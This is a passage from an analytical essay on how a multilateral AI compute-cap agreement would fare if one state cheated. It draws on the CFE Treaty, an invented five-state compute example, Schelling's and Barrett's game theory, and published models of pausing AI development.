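The conditional treaty and the superintelligence draft make the United States and China essential parties, as Russia was to the CFE Treaty. Chips for Peace proposes a club of like-minded states and expects some states to stay outside from the start, so losing an ordinary member should change little for the rest. The club could also penalize a single violator by refusing to sell it chips, while its members keep following the safety rules. The CFE parties could not use their ceilings to penalize one state in this way.

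Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement, but they argue that leaders who understood the danger would act and that states could start with less demanding steps. Their sequence begins with a joint declaration by the two presidents, moves on to secure communication channels and confidential reports, and reaches limits only at the third stage. The incident channel and the statement in Shenzhen look like early steps of this kind, but Trump's plan to leave regulation as it is suggests that the third stage is a long way off.

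Even a signed agreement might be unenforceable against the United States or China. As examples of forceful action, the draft cites the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The draft argues that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everybody would carry it out. That may be true against a small state, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so both governments would have good reason to doubt the threat.

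The main objection to a club is that it leaves China outside. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so safety rules that delayed the club's members by much more than that would give Chinese developers the lead. O'Keefe argues that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain and can deny outsiders the hardware they need to catch up. But China is building its own chip industry, and O'Keefe accepts that if it succeeds, the plan would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". Admitting China would make the club much more like an agreement between the United States and China.

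The club also has an essential party, the United States, which is home to Nvidia and the largest cloud companies. Expelling it would hardly cut it off from AI, although the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control parts of the supply chain that it needs. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check powerful members that act alone, but does not spell them out.

Since 2024 the United States has used access to chips to manage its partners, but without setting common limits on AI development. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for chip exports, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies. The Trump administration planned to replace it before it took effect that May, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of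 each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) presents the framework as part of an "international megaproject", a shared effort to build AI. Members of O'Keefe's proposed agreement, by contrast, would have to regulate their own developers in return for chips.

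## What a violator would face if the rest of a compute agreement survived

Most of the states that stayed in the CFE Treaty after 2007 did not want to build up to its ceilings, so Russia gained little from their compliance. A cap on compute, by contrast, would hold the strongest states far below what they could build. If one of them broke the cap and the rest kept to it, the violator could pull far ahead. If the rest instead pooled their compute against the violator, it could end up further behind than if it had complied. No state has yet been in either position, so this section has to rely on an invented example rather than a historical record.

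### An invented example

Suppose five states could build 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units of compute without a limit, and an agreement caps each at 10. The numbers are made up and do not represent real countries. While everyone complies, four states hold 10 units each and the smallest holds 5, which is all it can build.

Then the 30-unit state cheats and builds all 30. One measure of its position is its compute divided by that of its strongest rival. Under compliance this ratio was 1.0, because three other states also held 10 units. If the other four stay at their caps, the ratio rises to 3.0. If the agreement collapses and every state builds separately, the 40-unit state overtakes the violator and the ratio drops to 0.75. If the other four pool their 70 units in one project, it drops to 0.43. The second column repeats the calculation with the 40-unit state as the violator.

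| What happens | The 30-unit state cheats | The 40-unit state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The other four stay capped | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| All five race separately | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| The other four pool their compute | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The 30-unit state has no reason to cheat if it expects the agreement to collapse, because it would fall behind its strongest rival instead of staying level. The 40-unit state would win an open race, so a collapse would leave it better off than compliance did. Only pooling would make it worse off. A threat by everyone to abandon the agreement if anyone cheats therefore would not deter the strongest party.

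If the 40-unit state is the violator, the other four must pool at least 40 of their 60 units to match it. They need the 30-unit state to do this, because the three smallest could build only 30 units between them. Even if the four pooled all 60 units, the violator would stay ahead if their joint project wasted more than a third of its compute on duplicated work and security checks. If the 30-unit state is the violator, pooling is unnecessary, because the 40-unit state can overtake it alone.

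The four could also pool only the 35 units they hold under the cap. A 30-unit violator would then have 0.86 times as much compute as the joint project, and a 40-unit violator 1.14 times as much. None of the four would exceed its own cap, so this works if the agreement limits the chips each state holds. But under the limit on training run size that Scher and colleagues propose, a joint run that large would itself be a breach.

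### If total compute matters more

Dividing a state's compute by its strongest rival's treats AI as a contest between the largest projects. That suits the training of new models, where one developer with a lot of compute can do what several smaller ones cannot. But a state also uses chips to run existing models in its companies, laboratories and armed forces, and for that its share of the world's compute may matter more. Using that share instead gives a different answer in the same example.

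| What happens | Share of the 30-unit state if it cheats | Share of the 40-unit state if it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 22% | 22% |
| The other four stay capped | 46% | 53% |
| All five race separately | 30% | 40% |
| The other four pool their compute | 30% | 40% |

Now both states gain from cheating whatever the others do. Pooling has no effect because it combines existing chips without adding any. Both states gain because the equal cap gives a state that could build 10 units the same allowance as one that could build 40, so the strong states' shares grow whenever the cap disappears.

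To leave a violator no better off by this measure, the others would have to reduce its compute, for example by refusing to sell it chips or by imposing the trade restrictions that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests. They would have to hold the 30-unit state below 20 units and the 40-unit state to about 17.

Caps in proportion to each state's capacity would also help. If every state were capped at a quarter of its capacity, the two strongest would have 10 and 7.5 units, and a collapse of the agreement would not change any state's share. Neither would gain by provoking a collapse, though each would still gain by exceeding its cap if the others kept to theirs. But weaker states might not accept a permanent ranking. Japan left the naval treaties partly over a ratio of this kind. The parties would also have to keep agreeing on each state's capacity.

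A violator may also care about the danger that led it to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two rival blocs, in which the bloc that breaks the agreement first improves its chance of winning the race, but both lose the reduction in risk that the agreement provided. The agreement is most stable when moving first helps least or when the lost safety matters most. In the example, the 40-unit state would have to value safety enough to give up 18 percentage points of the world's compute.

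### When the rest would stay restrained

The other four states give up different amounts of compute by staying under the cap. If the 30-unit state cheats, the 40-unit state has a third of the violator's compute while it complies, but could have a third more than the violator if it stopped complying. The 15-unit state gives up 5 units, and the two smallest give up nothing. The strongest state would probably suspend the agreement, while the weak states would probably keep it.

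The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) describes the general problem. Each member of a large group does better by ignoring a restraint, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone observed it. Schelling's k is the smallest number of members who would be better off observing the restraint on their own than if nobody did. When k or more members observe it, those who ignore it gain even more than those who observe it.

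How many outsiders a group can tolerate depends on the problem. Shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse need only enough members to make each share affordable, and it does not matter how many others use the light for free. Whalers who agree on a quota are more vulnerable, because if enough other ships catch whales without limit, those who keep to the quota gain nothing by it, however many of them there are.

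Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. In the model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), a country that restrains itself loses a fixed amount, and every country benefits, including the one that restrained itself. In one example with five countries, each country that takes part loses 4 and gives each of the five, including itself, a benefit of 3.

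| Countries that restrain themselves | What each of them gets | What each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

In Barrett's model, a country loses by acting alone but two gain by acting together, so the smallest group that benefits is two. All five countries would do best together, with 11 each. But a country that left the group of five would get 12, because the other four would carry on without it. They would get 8 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so a threat to stop would not be believed. A country would also gain by leaving a group of four or three. If it left a group of two, it would get 0 instead of 2, because the last member would lose 1 by continuing alone and would therefore stop. The model therefore predicts a treaty with two members and three free riders.

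If the cost in the same formula rises from 4 to 13, four countries would lose 1 each by restraining themselves, while five would gain 2 each. No country leaves, because one departure would end the agreement. But universal restraint is worth only 2 to each country instead of 11. Barrett concludes that many countries can sustain full cooperation by themselves only when the total gains from it are small.

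A treaty that easily survives the loss of a member gives its members little reason to stay. Russia could count on the other CFE parties to keep complying after 2007 because they would have gained nothing by stopping. A compute agreement would have the same weakness if its strong members found it valuable even without the violator.

Work on other shared problems has found similar limits. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes how, when a country leaves an environmental coalition, the remaining members punish it by reducing their own efforts, which also hurts them. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, no more than three countries sign in the basic model, but stable groups may be much larger when countries trade with each other. That could matter for a compute agreement, since its members can trade chips.

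Barrett assumes that countries are identical and can see what the others do. Neither is true of states with compute. Because these states differ, it matters which of them remain as well as how many. In the invented example, the three smallest states could keep the agreement forever without affecting the race between the two largest. An agreement could name the states it depends on and lapse if one of them broke it. The certainty of collapse would deter the 30-unit state but, on the figures above, would suit the 40-unit state.

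Whether restraint is still worthwhile after a violation also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower, in which each country's project carries its own risk of catastrophe. A leader that pauses therefore removes one source of danger even if the follower races. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms, though they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of safety research. Once a violator is in front, a rival that stays behind it does not reduce the risk by pausing, so the other parties would have little reason to hold back until they had caught up.

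### What else the violator would lose

The remaining parties could stop sending the violator their declarations. It would then no longer know how many chips they had, where those chips were, or whether each party was still under its cap. Russia lost only some military detail when the NATO members did this in 2011. A state trying to stay ahead in AI would miss the information more, because it would have to guess the size of its lead. It might overestimate how many chips the others had and build even more, so withholding data could speed up the race it was meant to discourage.

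The violator would also lose its right to inspect other parties. That loss would matter to a state that feared a secret project elsewhere, and the state could not reasonably object, since it had refused others the same access. It could still spot large new data centres by satellite, but it could not tell what the chips inside were doing.

Shared research could be worth more than either. Gan assumes a follower that is six months behind and gets about 81 per cent of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, or 14.9 months if the flow of ideas were halved. But the remaining parties can withhold only research they have not published. The plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, would make AI research transparent to everyone, so a violator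 could go on reading it.

A vote on the rules is worth little to a state that no longer follows them, but the remaining parties might set safety standards or divide up benefits on terms that the violator would have to accept if it wanted to return. A violator that kept its vote could also block findings against itself, as Russia could and as the United States or China could under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The violator's reputation would suffer too, which according to Finke matters more if states with and without advanced AI go on trading with each other.

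The violator could recover some of these losses through a friendly member. Poland feared that Belarus might pass treaty data to Russia, and a compute agreement would have the same weakness. In the invented example, the 5-unit state has little effect on the balance of compute, but as a member in good standing it would receive the other parties' declarations and could pass them to the violator without anyone being able to prove it. If the other parties had stopped selling chips to the violator, the 5-unit state could also buy chips and let the violator use them remotely. Its cap would let it hold 5 units that it could not have built itself.

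The others could send the friendly state less data, but that would breach their duties to a state that had not been shown to have done anything wrong. A better arrangement would divide the data from the start. Every party might receive totals and inspectors' conclusions, while only the inspectors would receive the location of chips and details of training runs. The remaining parties would then have less information of their own to act on when they suspected a violation.

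### Whether pooling would restore the danger

In the invented example, the largest project has 10 units under the agreement and 40 in an open race. If the others pool their units against the 30-unit state, the largest project would have 70, more than in the race the agreement was meant to prevent. If the danger comes from the most capable system anybody builds, pooling would be the most dangerous of the responses.

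Defenders of pooling could answer that a project with a long lead has time to be careful. Gan's model gives this some support. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race at full speed. If the leader instead spends 5 per cent of its compute on making its AI more capable and 25 per cent on safety, the chance falls to 41 per cent, even with the follower still racing. A verified 36-month pause by both countries would reduce it to 2.3 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions from the AI Futures Project, and on the danger ending when the first country finishes. If the follower's project instead continued to the end on its own, a 24-month pause would leave the chance at 79 per cent.

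So careful pooling might be much safer than an open race but much worse than compliance. It also requires the pooled project to stay disciplined once it is ahead. This is an assumption of the model, and real governments might not manage it.

When a race is that dangerous, the threat to respond to cheating is also hard to believe. In Gan's model, a government that has caught a rival cheating would want to restart its own program if the strategic position it would regain, weighted by the chance of surviving, is worth more than the added cost and risk. With the milder risks in the basic game, restarting is worthwhile, with a gain of 1.2 against a cost of 0.8. With the risks in the main scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting, so no amount of inspection can deter the follower. The threat works only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race survivable enough.

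Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low, that only restraint is stable when the risk is high, and that either can last at levels in between. So if the risk is high, a state that understood it would not want to cheat. But a state that thought the risk was small might cheat and expect rivals that thought it was large to hold back.

### Whether rivals would pool

The states that would have to pool their compute may distrust each other as much as they distrust the violator. If the 30-unit state were the violator, the 40-unit state would supply 57 per cent of the joint project's compute and might control whatever the project built. The smaller states would have given up their own compute in exchange for a promise. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead,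 who gets access to the best research, or who may inspect sites linked to the military. That argument concerns a slowdown between the United States and China, but partners in a joint project would face all of these questions at once.

Researchers have often compared joint AI projects to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of equipment that none could easily afford alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts the comparison on cost but argues that the two kinds of project differ seriously. It calls a joint American and Chinese AI project "neither feasible nor desirable".

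The remaining parties would most need to pool their resources if the strongest party, the United States, broke the agreement, but that is also when they would be least likely to do so. If China broke it, the United States could lead a project with allies that already share intelligence and supply each other with chips, and they might not need to pool because American companies are ahead. If the United States broke it, an effective pool would probably need China to work with some of America's closest allies against the country that protects them. The United States would know how unlikely this was.

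Weaker forms of cooperation need less trust. Each state could keep its own project and share only safety research, warnings about the violator and spare chips. That would help the strongest remaining party, but in the example, the 40-unit state's strongest rival would still have 30 units.

### Whether the rest could respond in time

A violator may hope to finish before anyone reacts. Gan measures the time available as the time a secret program would need to overtake a leader that had paused. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later can therefore catch up faster, even though the gap in ability has not changed.

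| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Months for a follower with less compute to catch up | Months for a follower with equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

The two followers, one with as much compute as the leader and one weaker, both start six months behind. Inspectors who always found cheating within ten months would be quick enough to deter the weaker follower at the start, but too slow a year later. Deterring the follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the weaker one, because near-equal rivals have so little time to catch cheating.

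With the costs Gan chose, both countries would find the inspections worth paying for until about month 19. Each month needed to restart a program shortens this period by about four months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 32, and a verified commitment to equal safety research extends it to month 25. These dates depend on invented national payoffs, so the direction of each change is more reliable than the exact months.

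In the model, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive at the start of the pause, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

In Gan's calculation, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited out the full 36 months would overtake the leader for a time, but the leader would still reach the final stage first. In that case, the violation would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for instance in a military crisis.

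The remaining parties would also need chips to respond with. States that had built no more than the 10 units they were allowed could not quickly match a violator that already had 30 or 40. Even the record build took four months, and Finke reports that the fastest planned gigawatt site would take twelve. States could respond within days if the agreement let them keep more chips and use them only for running approved models, but any party could switch those chips to a forbidden training run just as quickly.

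### Responses agreed in advance

Much of the delay comes from deciding how to respond. The parties could agree in advance, as the naval powers did in 1936, on the specific increases the others could make if one party broke the cap.

| What the other four may build | Their largest project | Violator's compute compared with it | Compute of all five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each, as before | 10 | 3.0 | 65 |
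| Up to 20 each | 20 | 1.5 | 80 |
| Up to 30 each | 30 | 1.0 | 90 |
| No cap | 40 | 0.75 | 100 |
| No cap, with pooling | 70 | 0.43 | 100 |

The first increase halves the violator's advantage, and the next removes it. If the clause let only the 40-unit state go up to 30, the total would be 85 instead of 90, and the 15-unit state would have no excuse to expand. The naval clauses had no such limit, so Japan's shipbuilding loosened the rules for Germany too.

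If the danger comes from the most advanced project, matching the violator adds little risk, because the other parties never move ahead of it. But if every large project is dangerous in itself, even matching adds risk. Matching also leaves a violator whose attempt fails no worse off than before, so it has little to lose by cheating. To deter it, the other parties' response must go further or last longer.

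Barrett's work suggests a way to make the penalties last longer. If one breach ended cooperation forever, all the countries would later prefer to make a new agreement, and the violator would know it. A more believable rule makes the violator return to restraint first, while the others stay unrestrained for as long as it had cheated. In the example, the 30-unit state would go back to 10 units while the 40-unit state stayed at 30. The others would still be tempted to forgive the violator early. In Barrett's numerical case, they would resist only if there were just two countries, because in larger groups the punishing countries lose too much. A clause that set the period in advance would help a little, since someone would then have to propose shortening it.

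A violator cannot give back what it learned, though. A model it trained during six months of cheating would still exist after the violator returned to its cap. The agreement would have to require the violator to lock away or delete the model, and inspectors could not be sure that no copy remained.

Critics often fault the AI Futures Project's plan for lacking intermediate steps. The United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's compute, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that the plan describes almost nothing between a dispute and that destruction. The critique's author doubts that a government would let a rival have that much power over its economy on those terms. One side might even start the destruction for gain, if its economy depended less on chips than the other's. A member of the project replied that handling disputes case by case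 would still be better than having no agreement, and invited better ideas.

The critique also argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disputed judgment by experts. This problem applies to any set of steps. Steps tied to chip counts or training run size would be easier to agree on than steps tied to how dangerous a model seems, but a violator that made its training more efficient could gain a great deal without triggering them. There would also be false alarms, and a state that wanted a higher cap might welcome one. States could use the channel for AI incidents that ABC News reported in September 2026 to ask the first questions before any cap rose.

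The waiting periods also have to fit the time available. Three increases, each with three months' notice, would take nine months. Nine months is short enough against Gan's weaker follower at the start of a pause, but too long a year later, and too long from the first day against a follower with equal compute. An agreement that lasted several years would need shorter waits each year, or inspections that could catch a violator while it was still building.

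### Where the European comparison fails

Unlike the CFE ceilings, an effective compute cap would constrain the strongest parties from the first day. If one party broke the agreement, the others would therefore be less likely to keep complying for sixteen years, as NATO members did, and their threat to stop would be more credible than NATO's would have been. The states most likely to keep complying are those like the two smallest in the example, which cannot reach the cap anyway.

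The European parties that carried on were also mostly NATO allies, with joint commands and plans for fighting together, so their security ties did not depend on the treaty. The members of a compute agreement might share only a fear of AI. If China were the violator, the other members would somewhat resemble the states that remained after Russia's suspension. If the United States were the violator, they would include a large American rival and several countries that rely on American protection, and the European case offers no precedent for that.

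Tanks are also slow to build, and having more of them does not help a state build the next ones. The NATO members took almost four years to stop sending Russia their data, but the delay did not change the military balance much, and a state that found itself short of tanks in 2011 could order more and eventually catch up. Four years is longer than any of the periods in which Gan's follower overtakes a paused leader. AI systems now help to build their successors, so a violator's early lead might grow while other governments were still discussing how to respond, and a state that fell behind might find that the violator was improving faster than it could.
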